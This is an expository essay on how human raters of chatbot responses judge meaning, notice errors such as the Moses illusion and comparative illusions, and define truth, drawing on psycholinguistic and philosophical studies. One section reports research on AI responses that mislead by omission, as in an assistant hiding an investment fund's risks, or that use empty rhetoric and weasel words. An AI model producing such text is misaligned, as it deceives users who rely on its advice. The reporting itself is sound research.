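A reader may judge a sentence meaningful because they have found an interpretation, or only because they feel sure that one exists. For most sentences the feeling is right, so the difference doesn't matter. It matters for fluent sentences that seem to have a meaning but don't, which linguists call linguistic illusions. A rater with a long queue of responses has good reason to trust the feeling.

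When raters see a sentence on its own, they may also invent a context for it. Schütze cites Crain and Steedman's point that giving people no context is not neutral, because each reader supplies a context that the experimenter can't see. In a study by Heringer, none of 20 people accepted "John left until 6 pm" by itself. When Heringer explained that John had left earlier and would be back at 6, 15 of 39 people accepted it. Those who still rejected it presumably understood the explanation, so knowing what a speaker means is not always enough to make people accept a sentence.

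People's judgments of a sentence also depend on the sentences around it. Snow had people judge 20 sentences mixed in with either good or dreadful ones, and 18 of the 20 were accepted more often among the dreadful ones. Heringer and Snow both asked about acceptability, which includes grammar, so their results may not apply exactly to judgments of whether a sentence makes sense. But a rater who has just read three pages of gibberish probably judges the next response by a different standard from one who has been reading good prose.

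### What happens when readers get a context

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026), the source of the thunderstorm example. Olsen and Padó took 200 odd, impossible or meaningless sentences, 40 from each of five datasets built by other researchers. They included "Every pie knows Eva", "A plane entered a car" and "The date was a bus."

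Olsen and Padó wanted to distinguish anomalous sentences, which are strange alone but can be interpreted in a suitable context, from pure nonsense, such as "settling dog transparent", for which no context helps. They had two small language models, Microsoft's Phi 4 Mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, write a context for each sentence. Sixteen crowdworkers then rated how much each sentence made sense, from 1 ("nonsensical") to 7 ("makes sense"), first alone and then with one of the contexts. Two workers rated each sentence-context pair, which gave 800 ratings without context and 800 with context.

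| | Average without context | Average with context |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts by Phi | 3.87 | 5.33 |
| Contexts by Llama | 3.85 | 5.38 |

Even without a context, the average rating was close to the middle of the scale. Raters were especially generous to sentences labelled impossible in a dataset called ADEPT. Both raters gave the top score to 36% of these, including "An entangled mammal plays," which could describe a seal in a net.

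The contexts worked for most sentences, but neither model generated one that worked for "The posterity conducts the origin." For sentences that already made full sense, a context tended to lower the score. Olsen and Padó mention an earlier suggestion that the extra reading is a mental burden. Noisy ratings would also produce some of this drop, because a sentence that happened to get a 7 the first time could only get the same score or a lower one the second time.

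Raters also scored how easy it was to think of a context in which the bare sentence would make sense. Those scores tracked the "makes sense" scores so closely that Olsen and Padó left them out of the main analysis. The search account predicts this close match, but the two questions appeared one after the other on the same screen, so a rater might have given similar answers to both. The rise in the averages has a similar weakness. Raters scored a sentence, read a paragraph written to explain it, and then scored it again, so they could easily guess that the score was supposed to go up. A comparison with irrelevant contexts would have shown how much of the rise came from the explanation itself.

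Agreement between raters was weak, with a Kendall's tau of 0.164 both with and without a context. When two raters each thought one of two sentences made more sense, they picked the same one only about 60% of the time. Olsen and Padó call the relationship significant but noisy, and say this is common for judgements about words. Differences in imagination and effort, like those among Pollio and Smith's students, would produce such noise, but so would carelessness. The averages are therefore much better evidence about people in general than any single score is about a sentence.

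Two figures in the paper are puzzling. Olsen and Padó conclude that the datasets contain little pure nonsense, yet they write that raters marked 45.5% of the sentences as purely nonsensical without a context and 24.5% with one. These can't be the shares of ratings that were 1, the lowest score. Without a context, the ratings were spread almost evenly over the seven scores, so only about one in seven, or slightly more, can have been a 1. With a context, 56 of the 800 ratings (7%) were 1s.

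The paper doesn't explain how it arrived at the higher figures. They may count every score below the neutral 4, or every sentence that got a 1 from at least one rater. Either would fit the conclusion that little was pure nonsense. A low score without a context can't identify pure nonsense as Olsen and Padó define it, since the thunderstorm sentence rose from 1 to 6 once it had a context. The 7% is a better guide, although a more inventive context might have made sense of some of those sentences too.

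The two language models also rated the sentences and gave much lower scores than the crowdworkers. Llama's most common score for a bare sentence was 1 and Phi's was 2. Yet the same models could write contexts that made most of the sentences sensible to people. Olsen and Padó suggest that the models didn't take possible contexts into account when they were only asked for a score. The crowdworkers kept switching between bare sentences and explained ones, which may have got them into the habit of imagining explanations. If so, their average scores for bare sentences are higher than they would be in an ordinary rating job. Both models are also very small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how the models that now supply preference judgements would behave.

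Phi or Llama could invent a context for an odd sentence, such as an enchanted kitchen for "Some cake was talking about Brian". A rater who judges a chatbot has to judge the response against what the user asked. If a student asked for help sleeping before an exam, imagining an enchanted kitchen wouldn't make that sentence a useful answer. Raters of chatbots may therefore be stricter about odd sentences than Olsen and Padó's crowdworkers were, though the experiment didn't include conversations.

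### Researchers' own definitions

Researchers don't agree on what "meaningless" means either. Olsen and Padó note that the linguist Abrusán counts as nonsense any sentence that could never be true. That would include "2 + 2 = 5", which philosophers in the dispute over category mistakes use as an example of a plainly false sentence. Vecchi and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "residential steak" can be meaningless because it has too many possible interpretations, whereas on the search account, having several interpretations should make it easier to judge a phrase meaningful. In a 1973 study of word order, Scott and Mills measured meaningfulness by word frequency, which, as Schütze points out, is not what other researchers mean by a meaningful sentence.

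The Two Word Test, which Riccardi, Yang and Desai published in 2024, uses pairs of nouns instead of sentences. People rated how much sense each pair made on a scale from 0 to 4, and the researchers used the ratings to test language models. The meaningful pairs include "baby boy", and the nonsensical ones include "goat sky". Several leading models of the time, including GPT-4, repeatedly judged that nonsensical pairs made sense. Phi and Llama did the opposite with Olsen and Padó's sentences.

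The researchers counted the models' answers as errors because people had rated those pairs low. But "goat sky" could be a sky full of goat-shaped clouds, or the name of a paint. A model that accepts it may be failing to detect nonsense, or may be searching harder for a meaning than people bother to. A developer would want to know which before using the model as a rater, but couldn't tell from the score alone.

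### Sentences that sound deep

"Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" is a grammatical string of impressive words that a computer could have put together at random. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) asked people how profound they found such statements. In the first study, the average rating was 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. People who relied more on intuition tended to give higher ratings.

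The researchers took this as evidence that some people are too ready to see depth in empty statements. The search account is less insulting to those people. Words like "wholeness" and "infinite" are so vague that almost any uplifting thought will fit them, so a reader who looks for an interpretation soon finds one, and may then credit the sentence with their own thought.

Craig Dalton raised a similar objection in a 2016 commentary, *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, arguing that a reader in a contemplative frame of mind can find real meaning in a statement even if a machine produced it at random. Pennycook and colleagues replied that they define bullshit by how it is produced and had never denied that readers could find it profound. They also presented evidence against the idea that more reflective people are more likely to see depth in it.

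Raters couldn't use a definition of "meaningful" that depends on how a text was produced. They usually know nothing about that, so they can only report what they found in the text. If a developer asks whether a response is meaningful, a rater who had a worthwhile thought while reading it can honestly say yes.

Ratings of how profound a sentence is also don't measure whether it makes sense. "Newborn babies require constant attention", one of the study's ordinary statements, is clear but not profound. A rater who takes "meaningful" to mean "profound" would rate it below "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", and a rater who takes the word to mean "makes sense" would rate it above.

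Language models have also overrated grand-sounding statements. Herrera-Berg and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, gave models ordinary, motivational and pseudo-profound statements to rate. The models' ratings correlated with people's across the statements, but nearly all the models rated the pseudo-profound ones as more profound than people did. Showing a model a few examples of human ratings brought its ratings closer to people's, while asking it to reason step by step didn't. The researchers also found signs that RLHF increased the bias. One possible reason is that raters reward answers that sound thoughtful, but the study didn't examine the ratings used to train the models. The models it tested are also now several generations old.

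## Which defects raters notice, and what complexity changes

Most chatbot mistakes appear in sentences that are grammatical and read naturally, so a rater has to notice the mistake before marking the response down. Chatbots rarely write anything as odd as "The thunderstorm runs the portrait". A fluent sentence can go wrong in at least seven ways.

| Defect | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
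| Broken selection rule | "Every pie knows Eva" | Only something with a mind can know a person |
| False presupposition | "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" | It was Noah |
| Incoherent comparison | "More people have been to Russia than I have" | There is no second group to compare |
| Miscounted negation | "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" | The literal meaning is the opposite of the intended one |
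| Contradiction | "Where should we bury the surviving dead?" | Nobody is both |
| Empty generality | "Good sleep is an important part of a balanced life" | A student who can't sleep learns nothing from it |
| Plain factual error | "Caffeine leaves the body within an hour" | It takes much longer |

Broken selection rules are probably the easiest defect to notice, because a single word reveals them. Leivada, Mitrofanova and Westergaard (2021), in *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse*, make this point about the word "fireman" in "I will have to see my fireman", said by someone who is ill. How often readers overlook such a word is hard to estimate, since participants in experiments like Olsen and Padó's judge how much sense a sentence makes. Researchers have counted how often people miss several of the other defects. Some of these counts are surprisingly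 high, but they come from different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the defects.

### Errors that suit the topic

Most people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two", even if they know that Noah built it. Erickson and Mattson published the first experiments on this mistake in 1981. They asked four such questions and warned participants that some might be faulty. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people who knew the relevant facts still missed the error 52.3% of the time. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements and asked whether they were true, the figure fell to 26.5%. Raters who score correctness may therefore catch more of these errors than raters who only pick the more helpful response.

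In a third experiment, Erickson and Mattson tried other names, and the mistake disappeared when the question was about Nixon. Speckmann and Unkelbach again give 52.3% for the overall result, but Büttner's doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark* (2002), which tabulates two decades of this research, lists 35.8% for the standard version. Getting exactly 52.3% twice would be unlikely, so Büttner's figure is probably right.

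In 1991, Reder and Kusbit told some participants to ignore small errors and others to take every question literally. Those who could ignore errors were faster and more accurate. This is evidence against the idea that people notice the wrong name and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant, because noticing an error and then deciding to overlook it should take an extra step. Reder and other researchers concluded that people compare a question with what they remember only until the match seems close enough, as it does when Moses replaces Noah but not when Nixon does.

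Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people, who could mark any question as unanswerable. In one experiment, 200 online workers still gave the ordinary answer to 52.6% of the faulty questions, and excluding questions about facts they didn't know barely changed the result. In another, students could win or lose money on each question, up to a total of €12. Those with the most at stake gave the ordinary answer to 40% of the faulty questions, compared with 48% for students with nothing at stake. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy might therefore help only a little.

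Directing people's attention seems to help more. In a French experiment by Brédart and Modolo, listed in Büttner's table, people missed the wrong name 9.2% of the time when the sentence emphasised it ("It was Moses who...") and 34.1% when the sentence emphasised another word. In a Dutch study, people who had to put accuracy first missed 18.3% of errors, while those who had to balance accuracy with speed missed 32.9%. Kamas, Reder and Ayers found that people caught 62% of faulty questions when that was their only task, but 40% when they also had to answer the questions. Some of that gap may exist because people who were only looking for faults were readier to call any question faulty. Still, a HelpSteer rater, who has to give five scores, is closer to the people who had to do both tasks.

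Contradictions can be as hard to spot as false presuppositions. In 1993 Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of an air crash, and 60% noticed the problem. Only 17.5% noticed when the question was about burying the injured, who are also alive, and 23% noticed when it was about burying "the surviving dead". Readers expect the word "dead" in a question about burial, which may be why most of them missed such a plain contradiction. The type of crash also mattered. In another version, 26% to 46% of people objected to burying the survivors of a plane crash, while 73% to 93% objected when it was a bicycle crash, which brings fewer deaths to mind.

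Errors are harder for raters to notice when they fit the surrounding text. Language models often make errors that fit the topic, because they learn which words tend to appear together. For example, the false claim that caffeine leaves the body within an hour fits into a conversation about sleep.

### Comparisons and negations that seem to make sense

"More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until someone tries to explain what it means. The opening leads the reader to expect a second group, as in "than koalas have", but "I" is one person, so there is no second number to compare with the first. Linguists call such sentences comparative illusions. Other kinds of linguistic illusion do have a coherent meaning, but not the one readers take from them.

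Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, discuss the linguist Tim Hunter's suggestion that people start looking for a meaning, get close enough to feel confident that they could find one, and accept the sentence without finishing. That would explain why they struggle when asked what the sentence means. His suggestion also resembles Mistler-Lachman's account of quick judgements of meaningfulness.

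Leivada and Westergaard think that people do settle on a meaning, but one the sentence doesn't express. Most speakers in their research who accepted the Russia sentence could give an interpretation. Common ones were that more people than just the speaker have been to Russia, and that people, or many people, have been there more often than the speaker. Those who struggled to explain the sentence may have had a meaning in mind and noticed the problem only when they tried to put it into words.

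The paraphrases aren't conclusive, because a person could accept the sentence first and invent a meaning only when asked for one. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) cites other evidence that English speakers find comparative illusions more acceptable when they describe something a person can do repeatedly, such as using TikTok, than something people normally do once, such as installing it. This supports Leivada and Westergaard, because the reading "people have done it more times than I have" only makes sense for things people can repeat. But Leivada's own research in Greek found no such difference, and readers may differ in how they handle these sentences.

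The two explanations have different consequences for ratings. A rater who stops early accepts a sentence without taking in any claim, while one who settles on a nearby meaning takes in a claim that the response didn't make and might score it as correct.

Leivada and colleagues measured how often people miss the problem. They showed Greek versions of such sentences to 138 people who spoke only Greek in daily life and 138 who also spoke a language such as English or Norwegian. The first group rejected the illusions 39% of the time and the second group 56%. Both groups judged about 83% or 84% of the ordinary sentences correctly, so they weren't just careless. The misses include answers of "neither correct nor wrong", so some people had doubts. The bilingual group also took longer over every kind of sentence. They had all moved abroad as adults, so something other than their second language might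 explain the difference.

The head injury sentence is harder to work out. "No problem is too small to be solved" means that we can solve a problem however small it is. By the same pattern, "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" means that we can ignore a head injury however trivial it is. Zhang and colleagues report that people overwhelmingly take it to mean we should never ignore one. Few readers check whether the negatives produce that meaning, because the advice is so sensible. A rater could give full marks for correctness to a medical answer whose literal meaning is dangerous, although the mistake may do no harm if every reader takes it the sensible way.

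More time doesn't always help. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Russia and head injury illusions are robust, but another type appears only when people have to answer quickly or read one word at a time. Their example is "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear". Readers in a hurry seem to accept "ever" because of the earlier "no", while readers with time notice that the sentence is ungrammatical. None of the four language models they tested consistently reacted as people do, but the newest was a version of GPT-3.

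### Good-enough reading

All these mistakes fit a theory that psychologists call good-enough reading. In this theory, as described in *Do we rely on good-enough processing in reading* (Zdorova, Malyutina and colleagues, 2023), a reader works through the grammar while also guessing the meaning from the words and from knowledge of the world. The guess is often ready first, and if it is plausible, the reader may stop working through the grammar. This saves effort and usually gives the right answer, because most sentences describe plausible things.

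The best-known evidence comes from Fernanda Ferreira's 2003 study of sentences such as "The dog was bitten by the man". The grammar makes clear that the man did the biting. Ferreira asked people who had done the action or who had received it. *Is Passive Syntax Semantically Constrained?* reports that they reversed the roles on about 25% of trials. Zdorova and colleagues cite similar error rates for such sentences, 32% for who did the action and 26% for who received it. *Information Structure Influences Depth of Syntactic Processing* points out that the first noun in a sentence usually names the doer, so readers may have relied on word order as well as on what they know about dogs and men.

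Researchers disagree about when the mistake happens. Bader and Meng argued in 2018 that people understand the sentence correctly but have trouble retrieving the answer from memory when asked. Burnsky and Staub tested this in *Cloze completions reveal misinterpretation of noncanonical sentences* by having people fill in missing words, and concluded that people do misinterpret such sentences. Raters can look at the response again before scoring it, so they should do better than Ferreira's participants if Bader and Meng are right. But if people misinterpret the sentence as they read it, rereading helps only a rater who suspects a mistake.

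People sometimes misread easier sentences as well. Zdorova and colleagues describe a study in which readers saw "The fox that hunted the poacher stalked through the woods". Their brain activity didn't show the usual response to an anomaly, which suggests they thought the poacher was hunting the fox.

Zdorova and colleagues tested whether distraction makes readers rely more on plausibility. They had 71 Russian speakers read sentences such as "Dima worked with the doctor of the president, who treats small children". In Russian, word endings show whether the doctor or the president treats the children. The readers relied partly on plausibility, which favours the doctor, even when the endings pointed to the president. They relied on it no more when they heard three podcasts at once through headphones. In a second experiment, phrases shown on the screen beside the sentence made no difference either.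 Raters may therefore read much the same way in a noisy office as in a quiet room.

### How complexity hides a defect

Complex grammar makes a plausible guess more attractive, because working out the real meaning takes more effort. Ayasse, Hodson and Wingfield (2021), in *The Principle of Least Effort and Comprehension of Spoken Sentences*, tested this with 20 younger adults, aged about 21 on average, and 40 older adults, aged about 76. They listened to four types of sentence:

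| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler | "The eagle that attacked the rabbit was large" | "The rabbit that attacked the eagle was large" |
| More complex | "The rabbit that the eagle attacked was large" | "The eagle that the rabbit attacked was large" |

The experimenters made the real sentences longer by adding phrases such as "with the striped shirt". After each one, participants answered a yes-or-no question about who had done the action or received it. Both groups made more mistakes with implausible sentences and with complex ones. Complexity increased errors most when the sentence was also implausible, especially among older adults, whose accuracy on such sentences was close to chance.

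Ayasse and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen with mental effort. When younger adults understood a complex implausible sentence correctly, their pupils widened more than when they settled for the plausible misreading. This supports the idea that the misreading saves effort. Older adults showed the same difference for simpler sentences, but not for complex ones. The researchers suggest that people stop trying harder once they no longer expect the extra effort to work.

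Raters who take the time should do better than these participants, because they read instead of listening and can go back over a sentence.

People are less likely to catch a plain factual error in a subordinate clause than in a main clause. In a 1987 experiment by Baker and Wagner, which Büttner includes in the table, people heard sentences and judged whether they were true. They caught 88.9% of false statements in the main clause and 81.1% in a subordinate clause. In a second experiment, people read paragraphs and underlined anything false, and the figures were 80% and 69%. When "and" joined the two clauses, it hardly mattered which one was false. People in the first experiment may have missed some errors because they didn't know the facts, since Baker and Wagner didn't check what they knew.

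A rater is probably more likely to miss the false claim in "Caffeine, which leaves the body within an hour, can keep you awake" than in "Caffeine leaves the body within an hour," because the main clause of the first sentence is true and is the part the reader wants to know about.

Complexity can keep readers from noticing a missing verb. The sentence "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack" sounds difficult but possible. The clinic hired the nurse and the patient met Jack, but the nurse has no verb. The complete sentence is "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack." Readers have to match three nouns with verbs and tend to lose track of one. Leivada and Westergaard note that people also leave out such verbs in real speech and writing.

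### How complexity makes a sound sentence look defective

The complete sentence about the patient is grammatical, but most people find it incomprehensible. *Information Structure Influences Depth of Syntactic Processing* describes two studies in which people rated sentences of this type as easier to understand when a verb phrase was missing. If two responses differed only in the missing verb phrase, raters might well prefer the ungrammatical one.

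Negation has a similar effect in much more ordinary sentences. de-Dios-Flores (2019), in *Processing Sentences With Multiple Negations*, showed 28 English speakers sentences one word at a time and gave them two seconds to decide whether each was well-formed English. All three types in the experiment were grammatical:

- "The authors that the critics recommended have never received acknowledgment": people accepted more than 80% of these.
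- "The authors that no critics recommended have never received acknowledgment": they accepted somewhat over 60%.
- "No authors that the critics recommended have never received acknowledgment": they accepted fewer than 30%.

The middle sentence has one negation about the critics and another about the authors, so it is not a double negative. It clearly means that critics ignored these authors and so did everyone else. Yet people accepted it much less often than the first sentence, which differs by one word. de-Dios-Flores suggests that readers are still processing "no" when they reach "never", and so have to handle both at once. The pattern also appeared without a time limit, so time pressure doesn't fully explain it.

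The last sentence is a true double negative, meaning that every author the critics recommended has received acknowledgment at least once. Without a helpful context, English speakers tend to treat the two negatives as one and conclude that none of the authors ever did. A rater could therefore reject such a sentence as bad English, or accept it but take it to mean the opposite.

Whether a rater is wrong to mark down a hard-to-read sentence depends on the label. HelpSteer's definition of coherence includes whether a reader can follow the response, so a low coherence score for a sound but tangled sentence follows the instructions. A low correctness score would be a mistake, because awkward grammar doesn't make a true statement false. A simple choice between two responses wouldn't show whether the rater objected to coherence or correctness.

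### Ease of reading and judgements of truth

Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read and understand. It depends on grammar and on things unrelated to the content, such as the typeface. People may take the feeling of ease as a sign that a statement is true or well written.

In 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often. Repetition also makes statements easier to process, and its effect on judgements of truth is much better established. A 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies by Dechêne and colleagues found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation. Most of these studies used trivia that people were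 unsure about. A rater who has seen the same false claim in several responses may start to find it familiar, though that is an inference from the trivia studies.

Ease of reading also affects judgements of quality. In experiments Oppenheimer published in 2006, readers judged writers less intelligent when their text used needlessly long words. But complex wording doesn't always count against a text. In AI responses, both complex and assertive wording can influence how many errors raters report.

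Difficulty may occasionally make people more careful. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite a study by Song and Schwarz in which fewer people fell for the Moses question when the text was harder to process. A related study found that a hard-to-read typeface helped people solve trick maths problems, but Meyer and colleagues pooled it with 16 further attempts in 2015 and found no effect, so developers have little reason to expect such a typeface to improve ratings. Complex grammar also differs from a hard-to-read typeface because it uses up effort that a reader might have spent checking the facts.

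### Random sentences that pass as normal

A sentence can seem normal in every short stretch and still make no sense as a whole. In *Creating a Linguistic Plausibility Dataset with Non-Expert Annotators* (2010), Lambert, Singh and Raj produced 100 such strings, each eight to twelve words long, with a language model that chose each word based only on the two before it. (This is Benjamin Lambert, not the author of the RLHF textbook.) Some results were nearly acceptable, such as "From casual to classic in design and preparation". Others changed subject partway through, such as "A small fishing village in the same day delivery gift shop".

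The researchers paid online workers one cent per judgement and had ten people judge each string. They avoided asking whether a string made sense because, in their experience, this confused people, who could imagine a context for almost anything. They tried several other questions. When asked to choose between nonsense and a valid sentence or part of one, raters answered "valid" 48.9% of the time. When asked whether someone might overhear the string in conversation or read it on the web, they answered "yes" 40.9% of the time. The wording changed the result by eight percentage points, perhaps because the first question allowed fragments.

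The first two questions had no correct answer, so neither figure is a miss rate. A third question, whether a person or a computer program had produced the string, did have one. A program had produced every string, but people chose a person 43.2% of the time. That figure may slightly overstate the errors, because the model learned from text on the web and may sometimes have reproduced a phrase that a person had written.

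Pairs of people gave the same answer only 61% to 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21 to 0.33, and agreement was highest on the question about valid sentences. People disagreed more when Lambert and colleagues asked them to rate the strings from 1 to 5. A final group had to describe a situation in which the string would make sense. This took 54 seconds on average, compared with 10 to 12 seconds for the other questions. Much of the extra time must have gone on typing, but people who only had to click probably didn't search very far for a meaning.

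### Empty and misleading talk in AI responses

Modern chatbots don't produce strings like the one about the fishing village. Their emptier sentences are harder to pin down, because each is grammatical and makes sense. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied text that an AI produces without regard for whether it is true, an idea they took from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. They asked people to look for four kinds of it in chatbot responses, most of them about products or advice:

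| Kind | Meaning | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, persuasive text with no real content | 0.18 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | 0.11 |
| Weasel words | Vague wording that avoids a firm claim | 0.03 |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without evidence | 0.18 |

Ten people judged each of the study's 30 responses for each kind. They read a definition first and explained their answers afterwards, and the researchers excluded anyone whose explanation was unreasonable. Yet agreement was only slightly better than chance. It was lower than for Lambert and colleagues' random strings, although the two studies used different measures and tasks.

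Paltering was difficult to identify because participants saw only the user's question and the response. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has information about an investment fund's high risks but tells the user only that the fund has had strong returns. Participants could guess that something was missing, but they couldn't know. Ordinary raters have the same problem whenever a response misleads by omission.

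Raters agreed least about weasel words, which is surprising because the words are visible on the page. Part of the reason may be statistical. Liang and colleagues suspect that nearly all the responses counted as having weasel words, and such lopsided answers lower chance-corrected measures of agreement. The definition is also hard to apply. The paper's example, "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases", sounds evasive in an advertisement. But a careful scientist might write the same sentence about a treatment with weak evidence, and a rater who values honesty about uncertainty would want to reward it.

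Nobody established independently which responses were empty, so the miss rate for empty generalities is unknown. Liang and colleagues compared the majority's answers with those of a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The two agreed on 70% of the responses for empty rhetoric and 90% for unverified claims. Where at least eight of the ten people agreed, the model always gave the same answer. Some responses were therefore clear cases, but the low alphas suggest that many were not.

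In a second study, 300 people saw the model's verdict and its reasons before saying whether they agreed. They agreed 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the kind. The explanations may have helped them notice defects they would have missed, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdict first probably influenced them. No group saw a wrong verdict with equally fluent reasons.

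## What "true" and "correct" mean to lay people

A rater who notices an error still has to decide whether it makes the response incorrect or untruthful. The instructions for HelpSteer and InstructGPT treat this decision as simple, since they count a response as correct or truthful only if it gets the facts right. But in several experiments, about half the participants called a statement true although they knew it didn't match the facts, contrary to what most philosophers would expect of ordinary speakers.

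*Intuitive Theories of Truth* (Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues, 2026) divides a judgement of truth into three questions: whether a statement can be true or false at all, whether it is true, and whether to assert it as true. People may not ask these questions in order, or notice that they are answering them. But two people with the same evidence can disagree about what is true because they answer one of the questions differently.

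### Statements that can't be true or false

According to Oktar and colleagues, people may be reluctant to call a statement true or false if they regard it as a matter of taste or think nobody could ever find out the answer. "Tea is nicer than coffee" is a matter of taste, and some people think questions about God can't be investigated. Some people hear a moral claim such as "lying is wrong" as the expression of an attitude, while others hear it as a claim that is either true or false, like a scientific observation.

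Much of what a chatbot writes is hard to classify in this way. "Try leaving your phone in another room" is a suggestion, so it can be good advice but can't be true or false. HelpSteer's raters still had to score every response for correctness. One rater might give the suggestion full marks because it contains no false statement, while another might score how well the advice is likely to work. Both could justify their scores using the written definition, which asks for a response without mistakes.

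### What people say when asked about truth

In the 1930s the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss objected that philosophers made claims about what ordinary people think about truth without asking them. His study, published in 1938, drew on interviews with 300 people who were not professional philosophers. The interviewers asked them for examples of truths and asked whether truth is absolute and what all true things have in common. The interviewers knew little about the philosophy of truth, which was meant to keep them from steering the conversation.

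Asay reports in *Arne Næss's Experiments in Truth* that Næss found in his interviews every theory of truth that philosophers had discussed, but none that a majority held. Næss concluded that there is no such thing as the common-sense view of truth, and that people don't all mean the same thing by the word. The philosophers Robert Barnard and Joseph Ulatowski have more recently interpreted the interviews similarly.

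Asay accepts that there is no common-sense theory of truth but doesn't think it follows that people mean different things by "true". Two doctors can hold rival theories about what causes migraines while using "migraine" for the same headaches. They can only disagree about migraines if they are talking about the same thing. Philosophers also hold rival theories of truth, and few would say that they have been discussing different things for a century. Some of Næss's participants may not have had a theory until an interviewer asked for one. Næss remarked that he had never heard a non-philosopher offer a definition of truth without being pressed.

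If Asay is right, asking raters to define "true" would reveal their theories about truth, which may have little to do with how they use the word when they score a response. Næss came closer to studying use in 1953, when he gave 129 students at the University of Oslo groups of similar sentences and asked which ones made the same assertion. One sentence said that the university library had at least one copy of the Bible. Adding "it is true that" left the assertion unchanged according to 87% of the students, and 84% thought the same about "it is perfectly certain that", but only 10% did about "it is extremely probable that".

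Only 7% of these students still treated "true" and "perfectly certain" as equivalent when the sentence was negative, so they didn't think the two mean the same thing. Asay points to Næss's instructions, which told students to consider whether they could ever be justified in accepting one sentence but not the other. On Asay's reading, the students thought that nobody should assert something, or call it true, without being certain of it. A rater with that standard might hesitate to mark a claim correct when they are only fairly sure of it.

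Many people also connect truth with honesty. Huber, Künstle and Reuter, in *Tracing Truth Through Conceptual Scaling*, asked 149 people to list three features of "truth", "true" or "falsehood". About 70% of those given "truth" or "true" mentioned honesty, while only about 40% mentioned facts, reality or something similar. For "falsehood", about 70% wrote "lie", although a falsehood can also be an honest mistake. People can associate truth with honesty without taking "true" to mean "honest".

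### Whether Robert's answer was true

Reuter and Brun (2022), in *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth*, asked people to apply the word "true" rather than discuss it. In one story, Anne and Robert are on their way to a party, and Anne asks whether any of Robert's friends are there. Robert says that Jill is at the party, because she told him a few hours earlier that she would go. When they arrive, they find that Jill has changed her plans and isn't there. Participants had to say whether Robert's answer was true or false.

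On the correspondence theory, a statement is true if it matches the facts, so Robert's answer was false. On the coherence theory, a statement is true if it fits a particular set of beliefs. Reuter and Brun tested a version that uses the speaker's beliefs, and by that standard Robert's answer was true because it fitted everything he knew. Oktar and colleagues describe a version in which people compare a statement with their own beliefs, which would make Robert's answer false because the reader knows that Jill stayed away.

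Of the people who read this story, 59.6% called Robert's answer true. Others read about Maria, a watch collector who tells a friend that she has a 1990 Rolex in her safe, not knowing that a burglar has taken it. Of those readers, 56.8% called her answer true. Only eight of the 91 participants chose "not sure", so most people didn't consider these cases borderline.

Reuter and Brun then ran the experiment again with the content of the answer stated in the question, as in "Was Robert's answer that Jill is at the party, true or false?" For Robert, 23 people chose "true" and 24 "false". For Maria it was 32 to 16. Reuter and Brun write that neither result differed significantly from an even split, but a split as uneven as 32 to 16 would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. This doesn't undermine their main point that neither theory describes everybody.

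They also reversed the stories so that the speaker was right by luck. Robert forgets that Jill told him she wasn't going to the party and says she is there. She has changed her mind and gone. 65% called his answer true and 24% called it false. Maria forgets that she bought a Rolex and says she has no such watch in her safe. A burglar has stolen it. 54% called her answer false and 35% called it true. The results may differ because Maria still owns the watch, so some readers may have thought she was wrong about what she had.

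Huber and colleagues report that Reuter later replicated the divided response to such stories in English, German and Mandarin, so it is not peculiar to the English word. In their own study, they used a version of the party story in which Maria says that Tom is at the party. Three months earlier, the same participants had compared words such as "truth", "fact", "reality" and "honesty", choosing which of two was more similar to a third. The researchers used about a hundred such choices to draw a map for each person that placed similar words close together.

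The researchers predicted that people whose maps put "truth" nearer to "fact" and "reality" than to the honesty words would call Maria's answer false. The predictions were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. This suggests people bring a fairly stable idea of truth to the story. But the analysis covered only 58 of the 129 people who returned, because the researchers kept those whose maps fitted the philosophical theories well. The method might be less accurate for everyone else.

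*The Surprising Divide Over What Counts as True*, an article in *Reason* magazine, describes a 2026 paper in the journal *Cognition* with the same design. Of 128 people who returned after three months, 68 called Maria's answer false and 60 called it true. The three-month gap and the nearly identical numbers suggest that the paper is a fuller report of the same experiment, so it probably shouldn't count as another replication. A change in the wording of the question casts doubt on the article's conclusion that a bare majority believes truth is defined by factual reality.

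### Two meanings or two points of view

Ricciardi and Reuter, in *Truth and Perspective*, gave 435 people either the story about Tom and the party or a similar one about a man who is supposed to be in Boston. Each person answered one of six questions about the speaker's claim:

| Question, in the party story | "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Did Maria speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90% |
| Has Maria said the truth? | 74% |
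| Is Maria's answer true? | 41% |
| Is it true what Maria said? | 40% |
| Is the statement in quotation marks true? | 17% |
| Is it true that Tom is at the party? | 3% |

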